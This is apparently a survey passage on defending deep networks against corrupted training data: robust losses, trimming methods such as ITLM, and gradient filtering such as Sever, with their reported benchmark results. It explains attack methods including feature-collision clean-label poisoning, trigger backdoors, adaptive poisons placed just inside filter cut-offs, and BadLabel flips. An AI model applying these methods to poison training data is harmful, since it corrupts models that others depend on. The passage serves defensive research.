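# Outlier-robust training and semi-supervised representation learning as defences for deep networks

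## Corrupted data, attackers and the ways robustness is measured

Outlier-robust training methods fit a model to data that include some bad examples, while limiting how much those examples affect what the model learns. An outlier here is a training example that does not come from the distribution the model should learn, whether it got in by accident (a mislabelled photograph, a reading from a broken sensor) or an attacker put it there. Researchers developed semi-supervised and self-supervised learning because labelling data is expensive, and these methods train a network mostly or entirely on unlabelled inputs. Methods that cap the influence of any single example and methods that don't use labels both look like ready-made defences against tampered training data. How well they work as defences depends on what the attacker can change and how much the attacker knows.

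### Why average loss is fragile

Ordinary training chooses the parameters $\theta$ of a network $f_\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty for the gap between prediction and label. Every example carries the same weight, but the usual losses put no upper limit on the penalty for any one example. For instance, when the model is a single number, the mean minimises average squared error and the median minimises average absolute error. Ninety-nine values of 0 and one of 1,000 have mean 10 and median 0. If the 1,000 becomes a million, the mean rises to 10,000 while the median stays at 0. This happens because squared error gets steeper with distance, so the farthest point has the most influence, whereas absolute error has the same steepness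 at every distance, so a distant point has no more influence than a near one.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) considers $n$ values drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, of which an adversary alters a fraction $\varepsilon$, called the contamination fraction. Altering a single value can move the mean arbitrarily far, but the median's error stays of order $1/\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon$, provided $\varepsilon$ is below one third. More data shrinks only the first term, and no estimator can remove the second. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that if two bell curves have centres a distance of order $\varepsilon$ apart, an adversary can mix corrupted values into each so that the resulting data have the same distribution.

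Statisticians have two main models of what the adversary may do. In Huber's contamination model, from 1964, the data come from a mixture

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

where $P$ is the distribution of interest and $Q$ can be anything. The adversary picks $Q$ without seeing the sample and can only add outliers. In the strong contamination model, the adversary first inspects all $n$ clean examples, then removes up to $\varepsilon n$ of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. The power to remove matters more than it may seem. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a distribution in which only one value ever repeats, with probability $\varepsilon$, and that value is the mean. On clean data the task is trivial, since one waits for a repeat. An adversary who can move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points moves exactly those, and all information about the mean is gone. The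 same worry applies to any rare but legitimate group in a training set.

Robust estimation is harder in high dimensions, and images and network representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical point from a standard Gaussian distribution lies about 100 units from the centre. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the points and places them all 100 units from the centre in the same direction. A filter that discards unusually distant points keeps all of them, but they shift the mean by 1 unit, which is 100 times $\varepsilon$. Taking the median of each coordinate does not help much, because its error can also grow with the square root of the dimension. According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 either had this defect or needed running time exponential in the dimension. Spectral filtering, which dates from that year, looks for a direction in which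 the data vary more than clean data would. In this example, the variance in the attacker's direction is about 100, compared with 1 for clean data.

### Wrong labels

Label noise means wrong labels on otherwise valid inputs, and its structure matters as well as its rate. Under random noise (usually called "symmetric") with rate $\eta$ and $K$ classes, a label stays correct with probability $1-\eta$ and changes to each of the other classes with probability $\eta/(K-1)$. Systematic noise (usually called "asymmetric" or "class-conditional") depends on the true class. A table $T$ describes it, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ receives label $j$. For example, trucks may often be labelled as automobiles but hardly ever as frogs. Under input-dependent noise, the probability also varies between examples of the same class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion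 for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is more likely to misread than a sharp one. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) also lists open-set noise, where the input belongs to none of the available classes, so no correct label exists.

Random noise is the easiest kind to simulate, but human errors do not look much like it. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three online workers per image to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. A single worker mislabelled about 18% of images, and a majority vote was wrong on 9.03%. They also built a deliberately hard set, with 40.21% noise, by using a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one. A disproportionate share of the errors involved trucks and automobiles.

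In the published figures, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images, and at least one erred on 40.21%. These shares total more than 100%, so on about 240 images all three workers gave the same wrong answer (or CIFAR-10's own label is wrong). If each worker had erred independently on 18% of images, with errors spread evenly across classes, we would expect three or four such images. Errors are concentrated on the hard images, and asking more people does not remove them.

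*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) attributes the greater difficulty of systematic noise to the plausibility of the wrong labels. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) generated input-dependent noise by degrading images and letting a pool of classifiers relabel them. When contrast is reduced, for instance, a dog's fur and snout disappear and it could pass for a black cat. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for noisy labels, failed on some of these datasets in ways that did not appear at comparable rates of noise from imperfect labellers. A method's score at "40% noise" therefore means little unless the reader also knows which images were mislabelled.

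The gap between noise and attack is wider still. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, draws the line by who picks the examples: noise strikes wherever chance decides, while a poisoner has a budget and chooses where to spend it. With two classes and random flips at rate $\eta$, a classifier whose true error is $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of

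$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

For any $\eta$ below one half, this preserves the ranking of classifiers. At 40% noise, a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of the labels, and one with 10% true error disagrees with 42%. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 2, so telling them apart takes about 25 times as much data.

The guarantee for random label noise fails when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Diochnos considers classifiers that must assign one label to each group of similar inputs. An attacker selects groups that together make up 10% of the data and flips a bare majority of the labels in each, which is a little over 5% of all labels. The classifier that best fits the resulting labels is wrong on every selected group, so its error is 10% however large the sample. Deep networks are also more vulnerable than the theory of random noise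 suggests, because they have enough capacity to fit the wrong labels along with the right ones.

### What an attacker controls and wants

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model does. The simplest aim is to make the model worse overall. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 attack on the spam filter SpamBayes in which the attacker sends spam containing many words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. The labels in this attack are correct, since the attacker's messages are spam.

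A poisoner may instead want one particular error, or a switch that produces errors on demand, and leave everything else intact. One way to cause a particular error is a feature collision, which starts from an ordinary training image $x_b$ and a test image $x_t$ that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. With an encoder $f$, the part of a network that turns an input into a representation, the attacker solves

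$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

The first term moves the poisoned image's representation close to that of $x_t$. The second keeps the image looking like $x_b$, so that an honest annotator labels it correctly. A classifier trained on enough such images assigns the whole neighbourhood, including the target, to the class of $x_b$. This is a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example has a label that looks correct, so checking labels by hand does not reveal the poisoning.

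A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square onto 500 of 50,000 training photographs and label them all "ship". The model learns its ten classes as usual, but also learns to classify images with a yellow square as ships. Its accuracy on ordinary test images barely changes, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input that will carry the square.

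Adversarial examples require no access to the training data. Given a trained model and a test input $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$, within a stated limit $\|\delta\| \le \rho$, that makes the model misclassify $x+\delta$. Many papers write $\varepsilon$ for this limit, but it is unrelated to the contamination fraction. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that protection does not transfer between training-time and test-time attacks. Making a classifier robust to small changes around each test input may not reveal a backdoor, and cleaning the training set does not guarantee this robustness.

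The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which replaces each training input by the worst version of it within the limit:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that raises the loss and then moving it back inside the limit. AutoAttack, the usual test suite, runs four different attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and counts the network as failing on an input if any of them succeeds.

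Such small changes matter because their effects add up across all the pixel values. If an attacker can change each value by at most $\rho$, the loss can rise, to first order, by about $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at the common limit of 8/255 per value, which is hard to see, the loss can rise by about 96 times the average absolute gradient.

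### Learning from few labels or none

Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled and many unlabelled examples. One technique is pseudo-labelling, which uses a model's predictions as training labels. Another is consistency training, which pushes the model to give the same answer for two altered copies of the same image. A common method combines the two. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for a slightly shifted copy of an unlabelled photograph. Because this exceeds a preset threshold of 0.95, "cat" becomes the pseudo-label, and training pushes the model to predict "cat" for a heavily distorted copy as well. If the top probability is only 0.6, the photograph is left out until the model's confidence passes the threshold. However, many confident predictions can be wrong at once. Diochnos notes that pseudo-labels can be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the data,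 a higher error rate than most theories of label noise allow.

Self-supervised learning dispenses with labels altogether and makes its training signal from the inputs themselves. In the contrastive version, the encoder should give similar representations to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar ones to different images. For a copy with representation $z$, its partner $z^+$ and a set of candidates $z_k$ that includes $z^+$, the loss is

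$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. Say $\tau$ is 0.5 and two other images each have similarity 0.1 to $z$. If the partner's similarity is also 0.1, the encoder cannot pick it out and the loss is 1.10; at a similarity of 0.9 the loss falls to 0.34. Afterwards a small classifier on top of the encoder needs relatively few labels. Wrong labels cannot mislead an encoder that never sees any, which is the appeal for defence. Bad inputs still can, and attackers have learned to poison unlabelled data.

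### Measures, and attackers who know the defence

For backdoors and targeted poisoning, the main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it makes sense to count only inputs from outside the attacker's class, since a clean model would otherwise seem to have a partial backdoor. The attack success rate should be reported with accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a broken model that labels everything "frog" also has a success rate of zero when the attacker wants "ship".

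Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs that somebody has attacked within a stated limit. It is meaningless without both the limit and the attack, because a weak attack leaves more inputs standing. Zhao stresses the asymmetry: when a search for an adversarial example fails, either there is none or the search was poor. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly with a proof that no attack of a stated size can change the answer. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and the runner-up at most $p_B$, then no change of Euclidean length below

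$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, that radius is 0.64. For the same model and limit, the true figure lies between certified accuracy and measured robust accuracy. A model with 40% certified and 55% measured could be anywhere in that range. Certificates against poisoning work analogously, with the attack's size counted in altered training examples.

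Most published defences come without a proof of robustness, so the evidence for them is only as good as the attack used to test them. For example, a defence might round pixel values before classifying. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero, PGD can't improve its attack, and measured robust accuracy is high even though the model isn't robust. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, computes the gradient as if there were no rounding and then tests the perturbed input on the full model, including the rounding.

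Poisoning has the same structure, though the testing costs more. Goldblum and colleagues write the poisoner's task as an optimisation with training inside it:

$$\min_{X_p} \; \mathcal{L}(F(x_t;\theta'), y_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(F(X_p \cup X_c;\theta), Y)$$

The attacker searches for poisoned examples $X_p$ such that a model $F$, after training on them and the clean examples $X_c$ with labels $Y$, gives the target $x_t$ the answer $y_{\text{adv}}$. A fixed attack solves this problem for ordinary training, without accounting for the defence. An adaptive attacker solves it for the defended training procedure, including any filter, to find poisons that survive the defence. If the filter discards distant points, the attacker can place the poisons just inside the cut-off, all shifted in the same direction. Each attempt may require training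 a network again, which gives researchers a practical reason to test only fixed attacks. A low success rate in those tests shows that the defence stops attackers who did not expect it.

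## Losses that limit the effect of wrong labels, and training without the worst-fitting examples

In classification, as with the mean and the median, an example's influence on the model depends on the slope of the loss. Let $p$ be the probability a classifier gives to the label stated in the training set. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is $-\log p$. Its slope with respect to $p$ has size $1/p$, which is about 1.1 when $p=0.9$ and 100 when $p=0.01$. The steep slope at low $p$ makes training concentrate on examples the network hasn't learned yet, which is useful if their labels are right but pushes the network to learn the mistakes if they are wrong.

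Mean absolute error comes to $1-p$ for a classifier, up to a constant factor, and its slope is 1 everywhere. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses that lies between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

The slope has size $p^{q-1}$. At $q=1$ the loss is mean absolute error, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. Most of the experiments used $q=0.7$, which gives a slope of about 4 at $p=0.01$. The loss can't exceed $1/q$, which is about 1.43 at $q=0.7$, while cross-entropy has no maximum.

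The theoretical case for mean absolute error rests on a short calculation, which Zhang and Sabuncu credit to Ghosh and colleagues. For any prediction over $c$ classes, the values of $1-p$ for all possible labels add up to $c-1$. Write $L_j$ for the loss if the label were $j$, and $L_y$ for the loss with the true label. Under random noise at rate $\eta$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{c-1}\sum_{j\ne y}L_j = \left(1-\frac{\eta c}{c-1}\right)L_y + \text{constant}$$

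As long as the bracketed factor is positive, the same classifier minimises both the clean and the noisy loss. With ten classes, the factor is positive for any noise rate below 90%. For systematic noise, the result also requires, among other conditions, a classifier that reaches zero loss on clean data. Generalised cross-entropy only roughly satisfies the condition that the losses over all possible labels sum to a constant. With ten classes and $q=0.7$, the sum varies between 11.4 and 12.9.

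### What a flat loss costs

The calculation describes the minimum of the loss, but training may not reach it. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with mean absolute error for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) on clean CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and its accuracy peaked at 38.29%. With cross-entropy, the network reached 39.92% after seven epochs.

The reason is clearer from the scores that the last layer gives each class, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Raising the score of the stated label changes $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is near zero. The pull on the score is therefore $1-p$ for cross-entropy, $p^q(1-p)$ for generalised cross-entropy and $p(1-p)$ for mean absolute error. At $p=0.01$, the pulls are 0.99, 0.04 and 0.01. At $p=0.5$, mean absolute error has a pull of 0.25, which is 25 times its pull at $p=0.01$.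 With 100 classes, nearly every label starts near $p=0.01$, and the examples that pull hardest under mean absolute error are those the network already fits fairly well. Larger training steps don't fix this imbalance. These losses also depend only on $p$, which is low both for a difficult image with a correct label and for an easy image with a wrong one, so they don't separate the two.

Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version of the loss, which is constant wherever $p$ is below 0.5, so those examples contribute no gradient. With ten classes, $p$ starts near 0.1, so truncating from the start would exclude almost every example. They therefore trained on all examples for the first 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 (80 on CIFAR-100), then removed those below the threshold and repeated the selection every ten epochs. The table gives test accuracy on correct labels, in per cent, averaged over five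 runs.

| Loss | Slope at p = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 40% random | CIFAR-10, 40% systematic | CIFAR-100, 40% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 |
| Generalised, q = 0.7 | 4 | 87.1 | 76.7 | 61.8 |
| Truncated generalised | 0 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 62.6 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 67.0 | 45.5 | 9.0 |

Generalised cross-entropy helped against random noise but did worse than ordinary cross-entropy against systematic noise. The systematic noise relabelled trucks as automobiles, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and swapped cats and dogs, each with probability 40%. Only half the classes were affected, so about 20% of all labels were wrong. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that the network gives wrong labels high confidence when the classes are this similar. A correction that used the true table of how often each class is mislabelled as another was more accurate than any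 of these losses, reaching 88.1% in the same test. When the table was estimated from noisy data, accuracy fell to 83.6%, and on CIFAR-100 with 40% random noise the estimated version reached only 31.1%.

Symmetric cross-entropy, from 2019, tackles slow learning by adding a second loss to ordinary cross-entropy. The second loss is cross-entropy with the prediction and the label exchanged. It contains the logarithm of zero for every class other than the stated one, so a fixed value $-A$ replaces that logarithm. The loss then equals $A(1-p)$, which is mean absolute error multiplied by a constant. If cross-entropy has weight 0.1 and the second loss has weight 1 with $A=4$, the pull on the score at $p=0.01$ is 0.14, of which cross-entropy supplies 0.10. With these weights, hard examples and wrong labels both keep at least a tenth of the pull they have under cross-entropy alone.

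*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) used the exchanged term alone, on text examples that a detector had flagged as mislabelled and GPT-4o had relabelled. GPT-4o had already corrected many of the labels, but not all. The exchanged term beat cross-entropy in all 16 combinations of dataset and noise, but by only one to two percentage points.

### Networks fit clean examples first

When Zhang and Sabuncu trained with ordinary cross-entropy on noisy labels, test accuracy first rose and then fell. The network gave wrong labels low probability early in training, but that probability climbed quickly later as the network memorised them.

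Correct labels have an advantage because they are more common than any single wrong label. With ten classes and 40% random noise, 60% of cat photographs are labelled "cat" and about 4.4% carry each of the other labels. Features common to cats therefore predict "cat" much better than any other label, whereas fitting one mislabelled cat means learning something peculiar to that photograph. A network that had learned only how often cats carry each label would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.5 on a correctly labelled cat and 3.1 on a mislabelled one. If all the mislabelled cats were labelled "dog", the loss on them would be only 0.9. Current loss would then be a much weaker sign of a wrong label, which is another reason that systematic noise is harder to handle.

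The choice of when to stop training can matter as much as the choice of loss. For the figures in the table, Zhang and Sabuncu kept each network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which gave even cross-entropy some protection from memorisation. They also trained a smaller network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and reported accuracy at the last epoch. Generalised cross-entropy, which has a gentler slope than cross-entropy, only postponed memorisation in this setting and got 64.8%, barely above the 62.4% for cross-entropy. Mean absolute error, the flattest loss, got 74.3%, and the truncated loss, which removes examples, got 79.1%.

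Co-teaching relies on wrongly labelled examples tending to have higher loss early in training. It trains two networks together, and in each small batch each network picks the lowest-loss examples for the other to learn from. If one network begins to memorise a wrong label, the other may still reject it. The user has to set the share of examples to drop. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that this share is hard to estimate and varies from batch to batch. Chance causes some of this variation. In batches of 128 drawn from data with 40% wrong labels, the number of wrong labels averages 51 but often differs from that by five or six. DivideMix avoids a fixed share by using losses across the whole training set to separate out suspect images, which it then reuses without their labels.

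### Iterative trimmed loss minimisation

Trimming means training only on the examples with the lowest current loss. Ideally one would search for the subset of a given size, and the model, that together have the smallest possible total loss, but that search is intractable even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, approximate it by alternating between the two. Their method, ITLM, works as follows on a deep network:

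1. Train on all $n$ examples and stop early, before the network memorises the bad ones.
2. Compute the loss of every example, and keep the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest loss.
3. Train a fresh network on the examples kept.
4. Go back to step 2 and select again from the full set, so that an example dropped in one round can return in the next.

Suppose the model is a single number and the data are six correct values of 0 and four wrong values of 10. The first fit is the mean, 4. The squared errors are 16 for the zeros and 36 for the tens, so keeping the 60% of the data with the smallest errors removes all the tens, and the next fit is 0. Repetition helps in harder problems, where the first cut removes only some of the bad examples. The next model is a little better, so the next cut can be more accurate.

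Shen and Sanghavi prove that this works for generalised linear models, in which the output is a fixed function of a weighted sum of known features. In the linear case, let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights, $\theta_t$ the estimate after round $t$, and $\sigma$ the scale of the ordinary noise in the outputs. With high probability,

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\star\| \le \kappa_t\,\|\theta_t-\theta^\star\| + (\text{terms proportional to } \sigma), \qquad \kappa_t \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

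Without noise, the distance from the truth at least halves in each round. The bad outputs can take any values, but the proof requires $\alpha$ to be below the true clean fraction, that fraction to exceed some constant, and the data to be sufficient for the number of features. It also assumes that only the outputs are wrong. In a neural network, that would mean training only the last layer, on features that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor changes the input as well as the label, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

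ITLM isn't consistent, so its error may not shrink to zero as the data grow. A bad example is kept if its output happens to lie near the current prediction, and it then pulls the next estimate back towards the current one. More data bring more such examples. In simulations with 100 features and large noise, extra data stopped helping. With noise a tenth as large, ITLM stayed close to a model trained only on clean examples until the sample size reached about 25,000.

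With half the CIFAR-10 labels random, ordinary training reached 64.74% accuracy and ITLM reached 82.51%. Training on only the clean half gave 89.26%, so ITLM closed almost three quarters of the gap. With 40% systematic errors, ITLM raised accuracy from 62.03% to 81.01%, compared with 90.14% for training on only the clean data. When only 30% of the labels were correct, ITLM reached 64.74%, far short of the 85.78% from clean data alone.

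In all these tests, Shen and Sanghavi set $\alpha$ five percentage points below the true clean fraction, which a real user would have to guess. They checked worse guesses on a small set of handwritten digits. When 60% of the labels were correct and the errors were systematic, setting $\alpha$ ten points too low gave 85.9% accuracy, slightly better than the 85.0% at five points. When only 30% were correct and the errors were random, setting it 15 points too low discarded at least half of the correctly labelled examples and gave 68.0%, well below the 80.9% with no defence.

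ITLM was also applied to an image generator trained on unlabelled pictures, 70% of digits and 30% of clothes. After five rounds, digits made up 97% of the selected pictures. With 40% clothes, however, the selection favoured clothes over digits, even though clothes were still the minority. ITLM selects the examples that the current model fits best, and these need not come from the majority of the data.

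### Trimming as a defence against backdoors

Shen and Sanghavi tested ITLM against a backdoor attack by adding images from another class, each with a small X or L drawn on it and labelled as the target class. The number of added images was 5% of the size of the target class, or about 250 in a training set of 50,000. ITLM discarded 2% of the data, several times the number of poisoned images, and ran four rounds with early stopping and one with full training. In one case the attack success rate fell from 97.50% to 0.10%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 90.3%. In the other three cases the success rate fell from 96–98% to 0.6–1.3%. They report that performance was poor without early stopping.

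Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, reran ITLM on 24 similar attacks, which covered eight pairs of classes and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the source class. In at least 17 of the 24, ITLM failed to bring the attack success rate below 1%, their threshold for a successful defence. When the attack made birds pass as dogs, with 5% of birds poisoned, ITLM only lowered the rate from 81.7% to 81.0%. It did get below 1% in three cases, but those attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time with no defence. One possible explanation is that Jin and colleagues trained for too long, with 80 epochs in the first round and 40 in each later one, when the method depends on stopping early. If so, the defence works only when the user picks the right moment to stop, and the user has no known poisons to check against.

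Neither group tested ITLM against an attacker who knew about the trimming, or against a clean-label attack. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) cites the original evaluation as its evidence that the method works in practice. Jin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their own defence, which also selects examples by loss. It shrinks the training set to a small group of examples that fit well together, repeats this on the remainder, and then has models trained on the different groups vote on which examples to keep. It succeeded against 22 of the 24 attacks above, 41 of 45 clean-label attacks, and 20 of 24 adaptive attacks, in which the attacker used the defence's behaviour on clean data to choose which images to poison. Selection by loss can therefore sometimes work against an informed attacker, although this one changed only the choice of images.

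### Poisons with low loss

Trimming assumes that bad examples are hard to fit, but for many backdoors they are the easiest in the set. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked training loss under nine attacks, and in all nine the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs. In six of them, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs, and stronger attacks were learned faster. *DLP* (2024) found the same early pattern in an attack with wrong labels and in SIG, a clean-label attack. When poisoned examples have the lowest loss, trimming keeps them and discards difficult clean images. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned and trimming removes 40% of the dataset, all of it clean, the poisoned fraction rises to about 17%.

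*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, suggests that networks learn poisoned examples quickly because these examples all push the network towards one class, so their updates point in similar directions, while clean examples push it towards many classes. It also reports that with BadNets, a simple attack that adds a patch to images and changes their labels, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones. Shen and Sanghavi tested attacks of this type, using X and L marks, and their network was less accurate on poisoned images early in training. Their good result probably depended on testing an attack that the network learns slowly.

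*Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolates the examples with the lowest loss early in training, rather than the highest, and then makes the model unlearn them. But a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell whether to remove the examples with the highest loss or the lowest. Decoupled training initially avoids this choice by learning the encoder without labels.

Trimming is better justified in linear regression, where *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced a trimmed loss specifically as a defence against poisoning. Some poisons may remain after trimming, but only if they lie close to the legitimate points, where they do little damage. This argument doesn't carry over to backdoors in deep networks. A large network can fit the trigger and the clean data at the same time, so a poison can have low loss precisely because the network has already learned the backdoor. Even in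 regression, the defender needs a good estimate of the contamination fraction. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that too low an estimate left poisons in and too high an estimate removed enough legitimate data to raise the test error, and it added a search for the right fraction.

An attacker can defeat the loss signal by changing only labels. *BadLabel* (2023) constructs label flips that a network learns before the correct labels. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped this way, the wrong labels tended to have lower loss than the correct ones after five epochs, and later the two groups became nearly indistinguishable. Co-teaching and ITLM would both start by selecting mislabelled examples. The paper's remedy is to perturb each label in the direction that raises its loss. The flipped labels were more sensitive to this and had the higher loss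 afterwards. The remedy separates these particular flips, but an attacker could design new flips to pass the sensitivity test, much as attackers have built poisons to pass outlier detectors.

### Correct examples with high loss

Trimming also removes correctly labelled examples, mostly unusual ones. In a set of 50,000 images with 40% wrong labels, 30,000 are labelled correctly. If ITLM is set to keep a fraction five percentage points below the clean fraction, it keeps 27,500 images. Even if it dropped every wrongly labelled image, it would also drop the 2,500 correctly labelled images that the current model fits worst. If a class contains a few photographs taken at night, they may be dropped in every round, so the network never learns to fit them. Average accuracy can hide this when such photographs are equally rare in the test set.

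Sun and colleagues point out that high loss may mean a wrong label, an image from outside all the classes, or a hard but valid example, and that hard but valid examples can make a network more robust. So besides using an image's own loss, their method accepts an image as clean if its nearest neighbours look clean, and treats it as belonging to no class if the predictions for two altered copies differ sharply. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, call the two kinds of example that selection by loss gets wrong "hard-but-clean" and "easy-but-noisy". When a method replaces labels with early predictions, the network can learn from its own mistakes and grow more confident in them.

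Researchers have increasingly combined or replaced these methods. Li and Zhu (2024) left robust losses out of their survey, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, because these had changed little in recent years, and they rated methods that include semi-supervised learning highest. New losses have since appeared in papers such as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026). Sun and colleagues still consider robust losses prone to learning too little and to failing under heavy noise, which fits the 2018 results.

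Nguyen and colleagues argue for repairing wrong labels instead of training networks to tolerate them. They train one network on all the data and another on examples that appear clean, and use the second to estimate which classes get confused with which. Once its loss has settled, a network trained with that estimate gradually shifts the labels towards its own predictions. Across six datasets of images and text, this removed about a quarter of the label errors on average. Under severe noise, models trained on the repaired data beat noise-robust training by 8% to 67%. These are the developers' own results, on labels that came mostly from automatic annotation tools.

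## Finding outliers by their gradients and features

Trimming uses only each example's loss, so it can miss poisoned examples whose loss is low. An example's gradient provides more information because it shows how the loss on that example would change with each of the model's parameters. Comparing gradients across the training set can expose a group of examples that all push the parameters in the same direction, even when none of them looks unusual alone. Defenders have applied the same idea to the representations inside deep networks. Both approaches use mathematics developed for estimating a mean in high dimensions.

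### Why a harmful group shows up in the variance

In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, the attacker's points, all 100 units out in one direction, shifted the mean and also raised the variance in that direction. The two effects come together. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points sits at distance $D$ from the clean mean in one direction, then

$$\text{shift of the mean} = \varepsilon D, \qquad \text{added variance} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2 \approx \frac{(\text{shift})^2}{\varepsilon}$$

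If the defender removes points until no direction has a variance above 2, the remaining outliers can add a variance of only about 1 and so shift the mean by only about 0.1. More generally, if clean data have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, outliers that keep the variance near that level can move the mean by about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whatever the number of dimensions. Outliers that raise the variance further are easy to remove once the defender has found the direction in which they raise it. In this example, nearly all clean points lie within 3 units of the centre along that direction, and the attacker's points lie at 100.

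Some outliers will survive such a filter, but the survivors do little damage. This holds only if the damage consists of moving an average.

### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, applied this reasoning to any model trained by minimising an average loss. At the fitted parameters the average gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. If the clean examples would still pull the parameters somewhere else, the outliers must be cancelling that pull:

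$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{bad}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g_{\text{bad}} = -\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,g_{\text{clean}}$$

With 1% outliers, their average gradient must be 99 times as large as the clean average and point the opposite way. Outliers that hold the model in the wrong place therefore add a lot of variance to the gradients. Sever looks for that variance as follows:

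1. Fit the model to the current examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient $\nabla f_i(w)$ at the fitted parameters $w$, and subtract the average gradient $\hat\nabla$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred gradients vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows).
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((\nabla f_i(w)-\hat\nabla)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Stop if the scores add up to no more than a set limit. Otherwise draw a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, remove every example that reaches it, and return to step 1.

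The random threshold makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. When the variance is over the limit, outliers account for most of the total score, so on average each round removes at least as many outliers as clean examples. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores, in each of a fixed number of rounds.

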